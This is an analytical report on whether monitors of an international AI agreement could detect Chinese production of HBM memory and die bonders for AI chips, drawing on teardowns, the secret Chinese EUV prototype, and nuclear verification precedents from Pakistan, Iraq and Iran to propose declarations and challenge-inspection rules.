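- The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the older 910C but only half the bandwidth, at 1.6 terabytes a second.
- A purported picture of the chip shows what look like memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM.
- The chip was in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.
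- Huawei sells it for "prefill", the stage in which an AI model reads its input, which depends less on memory bandwidth than writing the answer does.

The picture could be fake, and Huawei could have accepted slow HBM from a struggling supplier. Epoch AI also allows for a custom design somewhere between the two types. The main evidence against Epoch AI's explanation is Huawei's label, which TrendForce repeats when it calls both memories proprietary HBM technologies. Epoch AI's explanation seems more likely, but no published teardown of the 950PR has confirmed or refuted it.

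LPDDR does not need the tall stacks of precisely bonded dies that HBM does. If Epoch AI is right, half of Huawei's chips in 2026 would therefore not need HBM bonders. On paper, those chips would supply about 43% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate. Monitors who estimated an upper limit on China's AI chip output by counting HBM bonders would miss these chips, whoever made the bonders. Counting every kind of die bonder would catch more, because the processor dies still have to be packaged.

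Other evidence suggests that Huawei is short of real HBM. In November, Stan (2026, *HBM smuggling*) reported that Huawei had told some clients to find their own HBM, and that smugglers were bringing it into China through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors. Wang and colleagues describe a similar route, in which firms in China recover HBM from partly assembled modules and repackage it. Two Huawei chips with the same name might therefore contain memory from different countries.

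### What a teardown can settle

A laboratory takes a chip apart by opening the package, photographing the dies and cutting through them to measure the layers. Markings and layout often identify the maker. TechPowerUp reported that TechInsights found CXMT's newest memory in retail modules sold under another brand, Gloway, and measured its cells as 20% smaller than those of the previous generation.

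The most useful teardown so far is of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. China had needed bonders only to join finished foreign memory stacks to the processors, not to build the stacks. The 800,000 Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025 therefore don't prove that China had learned to make HBM.

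That answer came five to eight months after production began. TrendForce (2025) reported that the 910C entered mass production in the first quarter of 2025. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had received the chip and completed its initial analyses, which it released to subscribers first. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, but by early December, at least eight months later, there was still no public teardown. A laboratory can buy a memory module in a shop, but Huawei sells its AI chips mostly to Chinese data centres, whose owners have little reason to give one up.

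One chip may also be unrepresentative. In Epoch AI's model, a quarter of the 950DTs made in 2026 use smuggled HBM. A laboratory that opened a single chip would have a 75% chance of finding Chinese HBM and might conclude that all 950DTs use it. It would need to open 11 chips, drawn at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one with foreign HBM. A laboratory that relies on brokers is unlikely to get even several, and those it gets might all come from one batch.

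The main limitation for anyone monitoring toolmaking is that a joint does not identify the machine that made it. A cross-section can show whether the stack has metal bumps or direct copper joints, and whether film or moulding compound fills the gaps. Those features identify the process, but two bonders that run the same process well should leave much the same joint.

### Whose bonders are in the lines?

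Monitors anticipated China's HBM, but public sources do not show whether the bonders used to make it are Chinese, newly bought from abroad or taken from a stockpile.

The circumstantial evidence favours foreign machines, at least for the first stacks. CXMT had received foreign assembly equipment by early 2024 and was meeting South Korean and Japanese toolmakers regularly that spring. A year later, Chinese orders for thermocompression bonders were rising as HBM2 production grew, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025). The article also mentions a Micron order for about 50 machines. Less than half that number would be enough for Huawei's 240,000 chips, even in the slow case.

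In May 2025 Chinese media reported that Hanmi had told Chinese clients it would stop shipping these bonders. If that was true, CXMT had a strong reason to try PrecisioNext's machine, which was unproven in mass production, and also a reason to buy everything Hanmi would still deliver. Hanmi exhibited at SEMICON China ten months later, so the halt may have been temporary, partial or just a rumour.

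Sales of hybrid bonders are no clearer a sign. Epoch AI reports that China's share of revenue at Besi, the leading foreign maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Besi's revenue includes other machines, and the buyers could have been preparing for Huawei's plan to stack processor dies rather than for HBM. No memory maker has said publicly that it uses a Chinese hybrid bonder for HBM.

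Neither the appearance of HBM3E nor its low yield helps much in choosing between these explanations. CXMT could have made HBM3E just as easily with Korean bonders, and an inexperienced memory maker could get low yields even with excellent machines.

The bonding process would be a better clue. Zakaria reported that CXMT was adopting mass reflow, but Wang and colleagues say that outsiders still disagree over whether it uses that or thermocompression with a film between the dies. PrecisioNext's machine reportedly supports only a few processes, such as the film method. If a teardown of a CXMT stack showed moulding compound between the dies, that would be evidence that CXMT hadn't used PrecisioNext's machine, the one Chinese thermocompression bonder that the press had named in 2025. If it showed film, either PrecisioNext or Hanmi could have supplied the bonder.

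The question may eventually become easier to answer as production grows. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM production to rise from about 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. If foreign bonder makers disclosed their deliveries and these stayed flat while output tripled, the explanation could be Chinese machines, a stockpile of unused bonders, or a higher yield. CXMT's yield has so much room to improve that better yield alone could account for most of the increase.

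## Tool programs kept secret

Almost everything outsiders know about Chinese bonders comes from firms that chose to share the information or had to disclose it to shareholders. A state that was breaking an AI agreement would have good reason to stop such disclosures. Monitors would therefore probably see less of a program that a state was trying to hide than outsiders have learned about Chinese bonders since 2023.

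### Why toolmakers talk

In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (October 2026) asked experts why China publicises machines that are years from commercial use. The example was Langdao Silex, a Chinese startup with a prototype light source for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought such announcements might be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity helps them raise money.

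An agreement that relied on counting foreign bonders would reverse the first motive, because announcing a tool program would reveal to the other parties that their count was incomplete. The other motives are harder for a government to suppress, since engineers would still want credit for their work and institutes would still want their next grant.

Publicity also causes false alarms. Ahn recalled the excitement a few years ago over a Chinese lithography machine of an older type, but had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. If a state silenced its toolmakers, monitors would see fewer false alarms as well as fewer useful signs, and any leak would deserve more attention.

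Some Chinese toolmakers already publish nothing about their work. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group was leading production of China's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the company had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations. Yet the company register showed that two state-owned shareholders had set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan in capital. Corporate and recruitment records also listed it at the same address as Yuliangsheng, a known lithography startup.

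By then the registration was almost three years old, and production had already begun. Public records show about 1.9 billion yuan going into several Chinese bonding firms, less than a third of Aishengna's capital, so a bonder firm would be even easier to overlook.

### What silence would cost

| Sign | How a state could suppress it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibits and press releases | Order firms to say nothing | Little, if the state can choose the customers |
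| Company filings | Use an institute, an arms company or an unlisted firm | Less private money |
| Patents | File in secret or not at all | Weaker protection against copying |
| Job adverts | Transfer people or approach them privately | A smaller choice of recruits |
| Imported parts | Use intermediaries, old machines or domestic parts | Delay, higher prices and often worse machines |
| Trials on customers' lines | Use one guarded factory | Slower learning |
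| Finished chips | Keep them in guarded data centres | No sales income |

The first four signs are easy to suppress. A toolmaker advertises largely because it has to persuade a chipmaker to risk a production line on an unproven machine, but a state can order the chipmaker to try it. Something close to this is happening in lithography. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that Huawei is investing in lithography suppliers and helping to get their machines into chip factories, including SMIC's. A Bernstein analyst called this a project management role and said a prototype achieves nothing until thousands of vendors and customers act together.

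An organiser like Huawei can replace the trade fair, but a new machine must still be tried out in a factory. TrendForce reported that new DUV machines typically need at least a year of repeated adjustment before they are stable enough for production. Bonders are simpler, but they need such trials too. A state could hide the trial inside a guarded memory factory, but the toolmaker would then learn only from that factory's problems, while a competitor selling openly could learn from several customers at once.

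A program that hides its purchases of parts tends to get worse parts or fewer of them. Yuliangsheng's DUV machine reportedly uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, the Dutch market leader. If both claims are true, the lenses presumably came from ASML machines or spares. Zeiss' customer list would not have revealed the Chinese buyer, but a toolmaker that relies on such sources can build only as many machines as it can find parts for. That would limit a lithography industry much more than a state that needed only eight bonders, the number calculated earlier for producing 100,000 processors a year.

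A state with an open bonder industry has an easier option. It could let its toolmakers exhibit, hire and sell as before, and send a few extra machines to an undeclared building. Monitors would see no sudden drop in the industry's public activity, but they would undercount its machines.

### China's lithography prototype

The best recent example of a secret toolmaking program came to light in December 2025, when Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. ASML, the only company that sells such machines, says none has ever gone to a customer in China. Two people who knew of the project said the team, which included former ASML engineers, had finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had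 not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Recruits to the project received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work, even with former colleagues they recognised. Huawei, which coordinated the wider effort, kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the full extent of the work. Many slept on site during the week, and those on more sensitive tasks had limited access to phones. The project took parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer.

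Many signs of the work were still public. Government documents showed that a recruitment drive begun in 2019 offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan. In March 2025, a state optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. A source credited the institute with getting the prototype's optics to work. Lin Nan, who had run light-source technology at ASML, led a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

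Lin's team also published its results, for example in *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025). *China Achieves Breakthrough in EUV Light Source Technology* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported in April that the team could convert 3.42% of its laser's energy into useful EUV light, against the 5.5% that a commercial machine needs. But a research group would publish such a result whether or not anyone was assembling a machine, and Asia Times found no public evidence connecting Lin to the Shenzhen laboratory. These signs showed that China was working on EUV, which nobody doubted, but they were little evidence either way on whether a prototype existed.

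One sign did point to a machine. All About Industries reported that on 7 and 8 March 2025, two X users posted a photo that supposedly showed a position-measuring part from a Huawei EUV system. TrendForce's *China's Homegrown EUV Machines Rumored for Q3 Trial Production* (2025) repeated the accompanying claim that Huawei was testing the system in Dongguan, with trial production due in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026.

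Specialists doubted the claim. Van Gerven (2025), in *The irresistible whispers about China's semiconductor progress*, called it highly unlikely to come true, citing many earlier false alarms. No Chinese firm was publicly known to have mastered even the much simpler machines that came before EUV. In May, Hutcheson (2025) dismissed the supposed machine in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* as "little more than a lightbulb", a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power.

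They were right about the timetable, since the Shenzhen prototype had still made no chips by December. But the team had finished building it at about the time of the rumour. The city in the rumour was different, and so was the light source, which was not the kind used in the ASML machines the Shenzhen team had copied. The rumour may therefore have been about another project, or a garbled account of this one. Either way, Van Gerven's argument relied on what outsiders knew about Chinese lithography, and a secret program staffed by ASML veterans could get well ahead of that.

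Outsiders got a credible account about nine to eleven months after the prototype was finished. The delay mattered little, because chips were still two to five years away. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. A similar delay would matter much more for bonders. In the earlier 48-month example, the toolmaker exhibited its machine in month 36. If it had hidden the machine and outsiders had heard of it ten months later, they would have had two months' lead time.

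Afterwards the secrecy about the program's existence faded. A Chinese state-aligned newspaper criticised the Reuters story without denying that the laboratory existed. In September 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). How well the prototype works remains harder to find out.

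### Pakistan's centrifuge parts

In the 1970s Pakistan began building gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the type of uranium a bomb needs. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took home centrifuge designs and knowledge of who made the parts. Pakistan could not yet make the best parts itself, so its agents shopped for them in Europe.

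Suppliers saw Pakistan's centrifuge program first. Van Doorne Transmissie, a Dutch firm, sold Pakistan about 6,500 tubes of very strong steel. Dutch officials tried to discourage the sale, but the firm argued that it needed no licence and went ahead. A Swiss company asked its government about selling high-vacuum valves and learned that the export list covered complete centrifuges but not valves. In Britain, Emerson Industrial Controls supplied inverters, which feed high-frequency current to centrifuge motors. The inverters resembled those in Britain's enrichment plant, and in 1978 the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked about the sale in Parliament.

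Britain tightened its controls later that year, after the first inverters had left the country. The buyers then switched to smaller parts. In 1980 Canadian police arrested three men in Montreal over exports of components that Pakistan could have used to build its own inverters. Anyone monitoring bonder makers should expect buyers to make the same switch from finished machines to parts.

By then the program was public. The West German broadcaster ZDF had described Khan's role in March 1979, and the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan the following month. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help more than it wanted to stop the centrifuges, and in 1981 it agreed to a $3.2 billion aid package. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands as early as 1975 not to arrest Khan, so that it could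 keep watching him.

Pakistan could enrich uranium for weapons by the mid-1980s, so governments had at least five years' warning. The evidence from suppliers was good because few other customers wanted such inverters or so many tubes of that steel. Among bonder parts, only pulse heaters and very fine encoders might be as revealing.

### What outsiders missed in Iraq

Iraq began its centrifuge work in 1987 and ran it from Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad. Because Iraq wanted to manufacture the machines itself, its program is a closer parallel to a secret bonder program than Pakistan's early purchases are. German engineers with experience of Urenco's designs sold Iraq drawings and advice, and foreign companies sold it machine tools.

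Some of this buying was visible. In April 1989, US Energy Department officials drafted a warning that Iraq's purchases pointed to a nuclear weapons program, but their superiors did not pass it to the energy secretary, a House subcommittee heard two years later. Most of the goods had ordinary industrial uses, and the US government saw Iraq as a counterweight to Iran. Between 1985 and 1990, the Commerce Department approved 771 export licences for Iraq, worth about $1.5 billion.

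Other purchases escaped notice for years. A small Bavarian firm supplied about 20 carbon-fibre rotors, the tubes that spin inside a centrifuge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong, but Rashdiya was not on its list of sites to inspect. Even after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors had exceptional powers, Iraq hid Rashdiya's role until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

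A different defector had exposed an even larger secret in 1991, a program to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets. Iraq had made much of that equipment itself, from materials that export controls mostly did not cover. Of Iraq's two programs, outsiders completely missed only this one, which relied less on specialised foreign parts.

Iraq had tested only a few centrifuges by 1991, so outsiders had missed a development effort rather than a working enrichment plant. A bonder program at the same stage would be more worrying, because even a few working bonders are useful.

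Intelligence tips have been decisive elsewhere too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and used its special postwar powers in Iraq. Its routine procedures prompted none of the investigations, but almost all the cases involved states that had not accepted its broader inspection rights. The count also excludes any undiscovered facilities.

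### Are secret factories easier to find than secret data centres?

Koopmanschap and Barten argued in July 2026 that covert factories cannot currently make frontier AI chips because the plants would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. Covert factories may become practical if smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous, but they think such factories would still be easier to find than the data centres that used the chips. Scher and Thiergart similarly judge that building a whole chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult", and that regulations with whistleblower programs might be enough to detect it.

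Neither paper tests its claim in detail. The claim is plausible for factories that make dies, because they need lithography machines and China made only about five advanced ones a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). That would barely supply one modest factory, whereas a secret packaging program might meet most of its needs with five good bonders.

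Part of the argument also applies to packaging. A bonder program needs a real production line for its trials and people who know how to run one. Both are scarce, and monitors probably already know where most of them are. A country with no memory industry would find it very hard to qualify an HBM bonder.

Staff can also reveal a program. Asia Times, citing Chinese media, reported more than 3,000 researchers in China's wider lithography, deposition and etching effort. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of telling outsiders in any year. With 3,000 insiders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 78%. With 100, which might be enough for a bonder, it is 5%, or 14% over three years. Whistleblower rewards would raise these figures, while false names and isolated teams would lower them. Program size makes the biggest difference, so staff are much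 less likely to expose a bonder workshop than a lithography project.

A packaging hall would probably be even harder for monitors to spot than a data centre. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draw about 10 megawatts, and satellites may fail to spot facilities much smaller than that. If the 100,000 processors from a year's secret packaging each drew as much as an H100, they would need 100 megawatts. The eight bonders that joined them would need about 0.4 megawatts, or one 250th as much, assuming a generous 50 kilowatts for each machine and its share of the clean room. From above, the hall would look like any other light-industrial building.

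For packaging, the data centre is probably easier to find than the factory, but only if the state gathers its chips in a few places. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment, so a state willing to accept slow connections between sites could scatter its chips.

The dies are harder to hide, because those eight bonders would use about 21 million memory dies each year, which would have to come from a stockpile or a large memory factory. If covert die factories are as impractical as Koopmanschap and Barten believe, the monitors already know about that factory and could look for the missing dies there.

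## What declarations and inspections would add

Monitors would need a memory factory's production records to look for missing memory dies, and they cannot get those records without the state's consent. An AI agreement could require states to provide that access and to declare who builds bonders, where, and how many. Nuclear inspectors have worked with similar rules since the late 1990s.

### What states declare about centrifuges

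For decades the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that states declared, which is how it missed Iraq's hidden enrichment work. Its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, extends declarations to some factories that never handle nuclear material. It lists 15 activities, starting with making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling whole centrifuges. The state must describe the scale of operations at each location.

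A second list covers exported equipment, including parts "especially designed or prepared" for centrifuges. Every quarter, an exporting state reports what it shipped, the quantity, the date, and where the buyer will use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm these details, which gives it two governments' accounts of the same shipment.

These rules have gaps that would matter for bonders. The transfer reports cover only exports, so they omit any centrifuge that a domestic workshop delivers to a domestic plant. States update their list of workshops by 15 May each year, for the previous calendar year, so a workshop that opened on 1 January could stay off the list for sixteen and a half months without the state breaking any rule.

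Inspectors also have limited access to the workshops. They are not allowed to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", but they can visit a rotor workshop to resolve a question or inconsistency. They must give at least 24 hours' notice, and they usually give the state a chance to explain first. During a visit, they can look around and examine production and shipping records.

### Iran's rotor tubes and bellows

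The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers put centrifuge production under continuous surveillance, a measure the IAEA described as going beyond the Additional Protocol. For 20 years, inspectors were to monitor all rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor. Iran gave them an inventory, and they could count and number each part, including those inside finished centrifuges. Iran also had to declare the machines that made the parts, such as those that wind carbon fibre into tubes, so that inspectors could monitor them with cameras and seals.

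Counting rotors gives an upper limit on the number of working centrifuges, but is a poor guide to how fast a state could build more. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* warned that Iran might be making many other components outside IAEA monitoring. If it left the nuclear deal (the JCPOA), it would then need to make only the rotors and bellows.

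The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran ended the extra monitoring on 23 February 2021. Under a temporary agreement (IAEA, 2021), the agency's equipment kept recording and the data stayed in storage so that inspectors could later fill the gap in their records. Iran had the equipment removed in June 2022. By then the agency had not seen footage from the workshops for more than a year, according to Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025).

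The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the production and current stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and could not restore it. Inspectors could still see about 20,000 centrifuges in Iran's enrichment plants, because older obligations gave them access there, but they did not know how many more existed. In 2024 they watched trucks bring advanced centrifuges into the Fordow plant. Iran had told them about the installation, but they had no idea where the machines came from, an official told Reuters. Monitors who counted bonders in known packaging plants, but not in the factories that build them, would likewise not know how many more existed or where new ones came from.

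Seals held up better than cameras in at least one case. Iran moved its part-making machines from a workshop at Karaj to Natanz. Inspectors found them there in April 2022 with the agency's seals intact. The machines were therefore not operating, VOA reported.

A declaration is of little use if nobody can check it. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. Seventeen months later, Iran had still not let inspectors into the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

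### Similar rules for bonders

The table adapts these measures to bonders and adds protection for whistleblowers.

| Measure | Gap in the public signs it would close | Secrets it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Declared bonder factories | Toolmakers with no website, filings or adverts | Production capacity and expansion plans |
| A serial number on every bonder | Unknown numbers of machines, and resales | Sales of each model |
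| Notice of every delivery | Orders reported without a customer or quantity | Customers' names and the timing of their expansion |
| Visits to qualification lines | Sellers' unconfirmed claims that a trial succeeded | Bonding recipes, speed and yield |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Factories that the state has not declared | Potentially anything an employee knows |

A declaration rule needs to focus on a specific part, as the nuclear rules do with rotors. The bond head is probably the best choice because few other machines need one. Stages, cameras and encoders are too common to list. As with centrifuges, a state could stockpile everything else and add the bond heads later. Machines that bond whole wafers would need their own entry. The list would also need updating as the technology changes. The IAEA's board can amend its lists on expert advice, and changes take effect after four months.

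Serial numbers would let inspectors check for missing machines without visiting every factory each year. Suppose a country has declared 1,000 bonders and secretly moved eight of them, enough for 100,000 AI processors a year on the earlier assumptions. Inspectors who looked for 250 machines chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. A state that built eight extra machines and never numbered them would pass this test. But an unnumbered bonder found anywhere would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what it was for.

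Unlike the nuclear reports, delivery notices would have to cover domestic sales. If they were due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, as under the Additional Protocol, they could arrive up to five months after a machine shipped. On the earlier estimate, production could start as little as six months after delivery, so in the worst case monitors would count the machine only shortly before production began. Thirty days' advance notice would be safer and would let an inspector watch the installation.

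Inspectors could also stay at the factory gate and check what leaves. American inspectors did this for years at the Soviet, later Russian, missile plant in Votkinsk, without seeing most of the work inside. A toolmaker might prefer this to visits to its assembly hall, although workers could get a bonder past the inspectors by taking it out in pieces.

Visits to qualification lines would reveal trial machines that have not yet produced revenue. These visits would also be the hardest measure for a memory maker to accept, because yield and bonding recipes are among its most valuable secrets. Monitors could avoid asking for the yield by assuming it is 100%. This would still give a valid ceiling on output, but if the true yield were 25%, the ceiling would be four times too high.

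Of the measures in the table, only whistleblowers could lead monitors directly to an undeclared factory. The others help indirectly, by ruling out innocent explanations. A cluster of bonder-related job adverts and parts orders is normally a weak sign, because ordinary toolmakers produce such clusters too. Suppose monitors can exclude the activity that declared firms explain, and an unexplained cluster remains in 40% of states with a program and 4% of states without one. Finding such a cluster would raise a 10% probability of a program to about 53%.

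### What AI verification proposals cover

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and recorded which measures each includes. The table gives their totals for the measures closest to toolmaking.

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Challenge inspections | 6 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 |
| Inspections of chip factories | 3 |
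| Financial intelligence | 2 |
| Export controls on chip factory equipment | 2 |

They have no category for declaring or inspecting toolmakers. They credit Baker and colleagues with measures to track chip production and use whistleblowers and other human sources, but not with factory inspections or equipment controls. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes the same measures and adds factory inspections.

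The total for equipment controls looks slightly low, because Scher and Thiergart also suggest multilateral export controls on chip production equipment. They also propose a registry of key production facilities, chosen by studying current bottlenecks in the supply chain. Hanmi's factory would be an obvious candidate, but a new toolmaker in a country that still buys from Hanmi might not qualify, because nobody depends on its tools yet.

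Of the existing proposals, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering toolmakers. Its definition of "AI chip manufacturing equipment" explicitly includes advanced-packaging equipment, wherever it comes from, and leaves the full list to an annex, which could name bonders and bond heads.

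Other proposals focus on the factories that make dies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends watching for new chip factories, inspecting existing ones and restricting critical equipment such as EUV lithography machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Neither figure is much help in assessing packaging, which needs little space and can use dies made elsewhere.

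Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade each method. Customs data miss chips that a state makes at home, and the same is true of bonders. Under their version of financial intelligence, banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, but a state could hide those purchases behind shell companies. A bonder program as cheap as Nuohe Jianwei's might not need shell companies, since a bank would see mostly wages and orders for common machine parts.

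### Cost, sovereignty and secrecy

Inspections seem affordable. The IAEA estimated in 2025 that applying the Additional Protocol and the 2015 nuclear deal in Iran would cost €10.4 million a year, roughly the price of six Hanmi bonders. A bonder agreement would have to cover several countries, but each has few factories that build these machines. Reliable funding may be harder to get. Voluntary contributions were to pay for 44% of the work in Iran, and in August 2025 the pledges covered only the next five months.

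States may object more strongly on grounds of sovereignty. The bombing in June 2025 hit centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. That doesn't show that the attackers used information from inspectors, but a government asked to list its bonder factories would take the bombing into account. One reply is that every party would have to make the same declarations, including South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. A state with no hidden factories could also use its declarations to answer accusations, though it could never fully prove that it had none. Harack and colleagues count this uneven burden of proof among the basic difficulties of verification.

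The Additional Protocol provides for "managed access", in which the state and the agency agree on how to protect commercial secrets and other sensitive information during a visit. At a bonder trial, staff might cover the control screens while inspectors counted machines and read serial numbers. A state can also reject individual inspectors. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral verification bodies and ways to share data while preserving privacy. The paper is concerned with chip tampering, but a neutral body could also hold delivery records and give governments only the totals.

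Confidentiality rules may not keep declared information from being used for sanctions. A delivery notice would identify which Chinese chipmakers use which Chinese tools, and American officials could use it to decide whom to restrict next. China would have good reason to refuse unless the agreement barred that use, and it might doubt that such a promise would last. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry, but they consider it worthwhile because they think a race to build superintelligence risks human extinction. A government that rates the danger much lower could reasonably disagree.

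### From a public sign to a challenge inspection

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a place where one party suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for them, and in an AI agreement they would let a party use public signs as grounds for requesting access. It is hard to set a threshold that does not send inspectors to every precision-engineering firm that hires a bonding specialist.

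Suppose monitors watch 400 such firms, one of which is secretly building bonders. They look for three signs from separate sources, such as a foreign supplier's record of an unexplained order for pulse heaters, a burst of specialised hiring, and a discrepancy in a nearby memory maker's die records. Each sign appears by chance at 5% of innocent firms in a year. The last two columns compare a careless program, which shows each sign 60% of the time, with a careful one, which shows each 20%.

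| Signs needed for an inspection | Innocent firms inspected each year | Chance of inspecting the guilty firm, if careless | Chance, if careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 57 | 94% | 49% |
| Any two | 3 | 65% | 10% |
| All three | Almost none | 22% | 1% |

On these invented figures, two signs from separate sources would be a sensible threshold for an inspection. About four in five inspections of a country with a careless program would still find nothing, but three wasted visits a year is not many. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year, as Wasil and colleagues note. One sign could prompt a written request for an explanation, as under the Additional Protocol. Sending 57 requests a year would be a manageable nuisance. An answer found to be false could count as the second sign, which would help detect careful programs that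 the two-sign rule mostly misses.

Some evidence should count for more or less than one sign. A detailed tip from an insider who names a building might justify a visit by itself, given how much defectors revealed about Iraq. Press releases and patents from declared toolmakers should not count at all. The signs also have to be independent, since a hiring drive and a parts order might both come from one harmless expansion.

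Inspectors would need to arrive much faster than they could under the Iran deal. Its procedure for disputed sites allowed 24 days, with 14 for talks, seven for a commission to decide and three for Iran to comply. Inspectors can often find traces of uranium after the equipment has gone, so the Additional Protocol lets them take environmental samples at any location they specify. Bonders leave no comparable trace, and a state could truck eight of them away in a night, so inspectors should watch the exits from the moment they request access. If they arrived too late, they would have to rely on power connections, purchase records and interviews with staff.

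A state under suspicion should also not be able to block an inspection. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China approves challenge inspections, and its "proactive" decisions require consensus. If an approval counts as proactive, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. If an AI agreement fixed the two-sign threshold in advance, a request would look more like routine procedure, and governments might be more willing to make one.
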